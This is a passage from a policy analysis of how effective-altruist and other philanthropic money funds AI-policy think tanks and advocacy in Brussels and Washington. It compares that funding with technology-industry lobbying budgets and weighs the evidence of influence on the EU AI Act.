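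Blum (2026) argues in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning commission, that entirely American organisations account for much of the total. Blum examined 21 institutes that work mainly on European policy and found that they received about €4 million from American sources in 2024, at least four times as much as from French donors. The American figure is a minimum because many think tanks do not publish the size of each donation.

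The published summaries of Follow the Money's findings do not mention ICFG. Its 2023 income of €2.66 million would have been less than 1% of the €350 million total, so whether the reporters counted it makes little difference. Blum's paper includes ICFG and describes it as funded mainly by two Dutch foundations, presumably Dreamery and Tanka. The paper counts three ICFG funders for 2024, all of one type, and ranks the think tank near the bottom of the sample for diversity of funding. Blum does not name the third funder, which may be Powoki, but the count alone does not rule out an American foundation.

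Blum's main concern about this kind of funding is dependence on one or two donors. For ICFG, that concern applies far more to Dreamery than to any American grantmaker.

The most recent report, a comment piece published on 25 March 2026 by Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex, is about staff rather than grants. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) discusses the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. He writes that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's focus on catastrophe has growing influence there. The article's opening summary gives no names or numbers and mentions neither ICFG nor Open Philanthropy.

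An official's "links" to effective altruism could be, for example, a past fellowship paid for by an effective-altruist donor or attendance at the movement's conferences. Only the fellowship would be a financial connection, and even that would not show that the donor still had any say in the official's work. The safety unit also needs people who have studied dangerous failures of AI systems, and effective altruists have funded a good deal of that research.

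### Distant catastrophes and present harms

The main criticism of this money is that it draws regulators' attention towards speculative disasters and away from harm that AI already does. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, made a version of this argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter, but object to a way of ranking problems that, in their view, lets those risks override everything else.

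The ranking multiplies a policy's chance of affecting whether humanity survives by the number of people who might live in the future. If the chance is 1% and trillions of people might live, the result is larger than any harm to people alive today. Loi and colleagues raise two main objections. The 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so it can't be supported by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss can. The method also treats rights as quantities, although many people think even a large benefit elsewhere does not justify violating someone's rights.

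Loi and colleagues add that the calculation gives more weight to disasters with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. That path to catastrophe may be as plausible as an AI system escaping control, but it is harder to model and gets less attention. They also argue that the focus on distant risks suits AI companies because it does not threaten their present business.

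This is a serious argument about priorities, but AlgorithmWatch offers little evidence that donors have changed priorities in Brussels. The example it develops is a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. As evidence that effective-altruist money and staff have spread more widely, it cites a review of European funding and press articles, including Politico's coverage of Washington.

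That review, the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), mostly covers the finances of groups working on AI and rights. The fund pooled money from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations, many of which expected to shrink or stop their AI work without further grants. The organisations relied heavily on three donors, the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Critics of effective-altruist funding thus often depend on private foundations too. They can fairly reply that their donors are less closely tied to AI companies, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

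Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder, denied that money motivated it or its grantees and said Open Philanthropy supported "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences for advanced models would protect the leading companies from competitors. Levine answered that such rules would put extra costs on those companies.

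Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that its fellowship programme does not select applicants for their belief in long-term risks. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

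A spokesperson for RAND argued that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubted that Congress could address both, because it might turn to AI only once before losing interest. The EU's AI Act covers both present uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission later proposed delaying the rules on hiring and credit, but no report connects that delay to effective-altruist donors.

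The criticism applies only partly to ICFG. Its reports on artificial general intelligence deal with the kind of future that AlgorithmWatch thinks gets too much attention, but its enforcement database is about laws already in force.

By autumn 2026 effective altruists faced criticism from opposite directions. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration accused them of promoting "doom", while the administration's critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. An AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), described accusations of alarmism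 and cult-like behaviour.

### Lobbying budgets

Defenders of philanthropic funding can also object that reporters treat industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as suspect. Levine and Zwetsloot came close to making this complaint when they pointed out to Politico that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

The complaint has some merit for articles that make a donor's beliefs sound sinister, but less for the coverage as a whole. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* also reported on industry's success in Washington, and European watchdogs have studied company lobbying in detail. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, for example, traced an argument against regulation from Google through trade associations to less obvious allies.

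The sums are also very unequal. Technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying the EU, 33.6% more than in 2023, according to a study by two watchdogs described in *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Another count gives €73 million for the largest digital companies. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) explains that this count includes only companies and associations that spend at least €1 million each, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

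There is no equivalent figure for FLI. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* notes that non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget in the EU register since 20 September 2021, a few months after FLI opened in Brussels. The closest substitute is FLI's total income. The German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists about €38.5 million in donations to FLI for 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation.

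| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | €151 million a year, published in 2025 | EU lobbying |
| FLI | €38.5 million in 2025 | Donations for all its work |

The donations FLI received for all its work were therefore about a quarter of what the industry spent on EU lobbying alone. FLI could spend more than this by drawing on its reserves, but a Brussels team the size of the one in 2022 would use only a small part of that income.

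In 2023, FLI also gave €365,000 to The Future Society, another nonprofit that works on AI policy. The grant made up about 18% of The Future Society's budget, and the EU register lists it by name and amount.

### Money, access and changes in the law

Press reports on this subject can conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a donor gave money, that the recipient gained access to officials, and that policy changed as a result.

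| Reporting | Money | Access | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico on FLI in Brussels | Named backers | Dealings with people working on the AI Act | Reported influence on the draft |
| Politico on Washington | Grants and salaries | Fellows inside Senate offices and agencies | Proposals, but no law |
| Follow the Money | At least €115 million | Experts' warnings | None shown |
| Bertuzzi on the AI Office | No grant in the summary | Officials with links to the movement | Presented as a possibility |

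The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the best claim to have changed EU law. Its staff profile *Risto Uuk* credits Uuk, its head of European policy, with helping to shape the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. FLI has an obvious reason to describe its staff's work this way, but the profile agrees with Politico's earlier account, and the final law includes such rules even though large companies had lobbied against them.

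Like FLI, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* opposed the companies' attempt to leave advanced systems unregulated. It based its case on present harms, such as biased algorithms that falsely accused people of benefit fraud. People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination were asking for much the same thing on this point, so it is difficult to credit the result to either group, let alone to one group's donors.

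The code of practice for general-purpose models then gave industry another chance to weaken the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders and lobbying papers to argue that large companies had succeeded in weakening the code. A similar study of effective-altruist groups would need to check their proposals against successive drafts and find out who else had asked for the same wording.

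Evidence of access to the Commission should be easier to find for recent years. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had begun publishing minutes of lobbyists' meetings with senior officials and extended the disclosure rules from 400 officials to about 1,500. Those minutes could show whom ICFG has met since January 2025 and what it asked for, but not who paid for the work.
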